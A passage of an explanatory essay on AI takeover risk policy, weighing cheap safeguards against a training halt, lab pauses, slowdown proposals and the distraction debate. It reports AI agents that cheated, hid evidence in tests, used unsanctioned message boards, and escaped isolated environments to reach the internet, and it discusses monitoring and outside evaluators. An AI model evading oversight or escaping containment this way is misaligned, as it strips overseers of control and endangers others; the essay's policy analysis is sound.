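0.1 × *p* × 1,000 > 1, so *p* > 1%.

The table applies both results to an invented low probability and to three estimates by forecasters and researchers. Those estimates concern extinction or similarly permanent disasters, which aren't quite the same as a takeover. Gains and losses are measured in years of AI's benefits.

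| Chance of disaster | Whose estimate | Net result of the cheap measure | Net result of a year's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Invented | −0.009 | −0.999 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | +0.37 | −0.62 |
| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 | +2.99 | +2 |
| 5% | Median AI researcher, 2023 | +4.99 | +4 |

The cheap measure is worthwhile under all three real estimates, but the halt is worthwhile only if the AI specialists are closer to the truth than the superforecasters.

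The loss from a halt might also be smaller. If developers only stopped training new models, people could keep using the existing ones, and the loss might be a fifth of a year's benefits. The threshold for a halt would then be 0.2%. But measures with only small drawbacks would leave less danger for a halt to remove. Five of them, each cutting the remaining danger by a tenth, would leave 59% of it and raise the threshold for the original halt from 1% to about 1.7%. It therefore makes sense to start with these measures.

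### Objections to the calculation

Critics can fairly object that the probabilities have no sound basis, since nobody has observed a takeover, but the calculation doesn't need an exact figure. Anyone who rejects the cheap measure on these assumptions must believe that the chance of a takeover is below one in 10,000, and that belief has no better basis. Credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for the halt, so the calculation can't show whether a halt is justified.

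The assumed effect of each measure is just as uncertain. If the cheap measure removed only a thousandth of the danger, it too would be justified only if the probability of a takeover were above 1%. Better evidence about which safeguards work would therefore be more useful than another survey of experts.

Another objection is that, by this reasoning, tiny chances of vast losses can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to keep his promise, a large enough reward makes handing it over look rational. Similarly, if a takeover would forfeit a billion years of benefits instead of 1,000, a year's halt would be justified at a probability of one in 100 million.

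*Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about risk, argues that unlikely disasters deserve attention because the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a persuasive case for attention, which takes little effort, but it doesn't follow that society should accept any precaution, however burdensome. A sensible decision-maker would want evidence for how the disaster could happen, and would check whether the precaution had a similar chance of causing one. The takeover warnings meet the first requirement better than the mugger's threat does, because agents have already cheated, cooperated and hidden evidence in tests. The 3% chance is also slightly higher than the chance of rolling a double six, so it isn't tiny.

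The most serious objection to a halt is that it may not reduce the danger. If only careful developers stopped, careless ones could overtake them. Safety researchers might also lose the chance to study more capable models before those models become hard to control. If the year's halt raised the danger by a tenth, at a 5% chance of disaster it would lose six years of benefits instead of gaining four. A higher chance of disaster would make the loss larger.

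A slowdown in American AI development might not give China the lead, though American opponents of a slowdown often say it would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They can train on American models' answers and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If those companies held new models back for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might not shrink. Restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

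These estimates are uncertain, but they weaken the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead. They offer less support for a complete, year-long halt by the United States alone, since a year is longer than the present gap between the two countries.

### Five options

| Option | Cost | Reversibility | Dependence on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring only | Low | Easy to stop | None |
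| Commitments triggered by test results | Low until a test triggers them, then possibly high | Easy, perhaps too easy, because the company can rewrite them | Moderate: a close rival makes them harder to keep |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Low, with some risk of leaks | Easy to end, though nobody can recall a leaked secret | Little |
| Coordinated slowdown | Moderate to high | Possible within months | High |
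| Halt | Very high | Developers can restart, but can't recover lost time or a lost lead | Very high |

Research and monitoring are worth funding on almost any estimate of the takeover risk, but they can't prevent a takeover unless somebody has the authority to act on a warning. A company's commitment to stop work if its models reach a set threshold in tests supplies some of that authority, and lets the company continue while its models remain below the threshold.

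OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. The new rules may be stricter, but a commitment is weaker if a company can change it as its models approach the limit.

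Outside evaluators could make such changes harder to hide. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the attack, whereas an evaluator with permanent access might have noticed in May that agents were using unsanctioned message boards. An evaluator might have missed them too, as OpenAI's own staff did. But admitting evaluators is a small burden, and a company can do it without waiting for its rivals. Like auditors, they would be more useful if the company didn't choose them.

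### The training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also tightened security in its research systems, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The company stopped again in September, this time for 11 days, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

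This is good evidence that a short pause can lead to specific repairs, but not that the repairs were sufficient. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI had also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training.

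Anthropic's pause was still in force in early December. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was strengthening safeguards and moving engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was inadequate.

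Six weeks is about 12% of a year. Even if the delay lost that share of a year's benefits, it would be worthwhile if it cut the danger by a tenth and the probability of a takeover were above about 0.12%. Nobody has shown that a delay would cut the danger that much. If one company delays a model by six weeks and then trains it in the same way, the delay achieves very little, so the work Anthropic does in those weeks matters more than the length of the delay.

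### Proposals to slow everyone down

Companies fear losing ground if they stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. A penalty of 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both.

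If AI companies' leaders really think that racing could end in a takeover, they might prefer a shared slowdown to racing ahead while their rivals slow down. They would then slow down willingly if they could verify that their rivals had done so, and inspections might achieve more than fines.

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder points out that the letter didn't call for a pause and that the signatories, who included Amodei, disagreed among themselves. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, similarly describes it as a request to prepare rather than to change pace now.

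The request was modest and sensible. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, so the world may or may not need a way to slow AI development. But negotiating and testing one could take years, so governments can't wait to start until they need it.

Others asked for faster action. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September called on companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. That week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

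On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But an endorsement is easy to give, and none of the companies had agreed how much to slow down or who would check.

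Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* explains that he wants federal law to require risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, along with independent tests and evaluators. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This limit would cause little delay while each generation takes months to build, but it could slow an intelligence explosion considerably if AI began producing better versions of itself every few weeks.

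Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. A company would have to demonstrate safeguards for each level before moving to the next. They suggested tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score means better predictions. Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity also doesn't measure hacking skill or willingness to obey, so regulators would need other tests as well.

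Amodei's plan is the stronger of the two because it would let a public authority block a dangerous model. In its proposal, OpenAI didn't say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without government backing, a joint slowdown might also count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the day he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He cited Meta's own decision to hold back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can act alone when it finds a fault in its own product, but not that companies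 will keep doing so if a delay means falling behind competitors.

Commercial interests complicate the debate. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, and a slowdown could spare the leading companies some of the rising cost of new models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, and his company earns more when others build more AI infrastructure. Legislators should judge each proposal by how it would work, including whether it restricts the leading companies at least as much as smaller ones.

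The US government can already affect when AI models are released. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its abilities. But restricting a model's release doesn't stop the company from using it internally.

Someone who is unsure about an AI takeover has good reason to support monitoring, evaluators and firm commitments now, and work on a slowdown that governments could verify. The case for an immediate halt is much weaker because it depends on a higher probability of takeover and on cooperation that doesn't yet exist.

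### Why a safer chatbot doesn't make a laboratory safe

Refusals, age settings and output filters protect people who use a finished product. A better teen mode or a clearer warning label in ChatGPT would have made no difference to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were taking part in an internal test. A training pause also doesn't help someone who gets dangerous advice from an existing chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on its consumer products while it paused training in August.

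Some measures guard against both takeover and more ordinary harms. Live monitoring and strict permissions can stop a research agent from attacking another company and a personal agent from emptying a customer's bank account. If employees can report near misses safely, they can warn about wrong medical doses as well as escaped agents. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps criminals from running it without filters and could make it harder for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

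GPT-4o's flattery and the agents' cheating both came from training that rewarded something slightly different from what OpenAI wanted. Better training that detects or corrects this mismatch could reduce sycophancy in chatbots and some of the misbehaviour behind the takeover warnings.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts may respond badly to a pandemic or a dangerous AI system. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how large the effect might be.

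### Whether talk of takeover distracts from present harms

Some critics think the warnings do harm by drawing attention away from fraud, bias and bad medical advice. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. The same month, Barrett and Hendrix (2023) wrote in *Safeguarding AI*, a report from New York University's Stern business school, that "hyperbole distracts from the task at hand". They argued that tackling present harms was the best preparation for any later threat to humanity, because it would give governments rules and experience to build on.

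Much of their advice serves both purposes, including less secrecy, more research into how models work, and stronger regulators. Their advice to test AI mainly in the laboratory and not on the public is also sound for consumer products, but in 2026 the laboratory tests caused harm too. Tackling present harms is good preparation only if it covers the places where companies build and test AI as well as the products they sell.

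*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected present harms.

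*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test of the claim in its title. In three preregistered experiments in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

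The headlines about threats to humanity raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than such a disaster.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about threats to humanity rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (*P* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its reported *P* value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

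The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but they can't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

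Campaigners who fear an AI takeover might win more support for precautions by talking about nearer harms than by warning of one, as long as the precautions they propose would also work inside a laboratory. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described such harms, including lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

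In 2026, legislators acted on present harms even as the takeover warnings grew louder. California's governor signed Adam's Law two days before Amodei's first essay, and New York's governor signed its restrictions on chatbots for minors the following month. Nobody can say whether these laws would have come sooner or been stronger without the takeover debate. It is easier to check whether a company has moved staff away from work on present harms. Anthropic says it moved engineers to safety work from teams that were making its models more capable. If it had taken them from a team that protects children or answers abuse reports, the critics would have a clear example of distraction.
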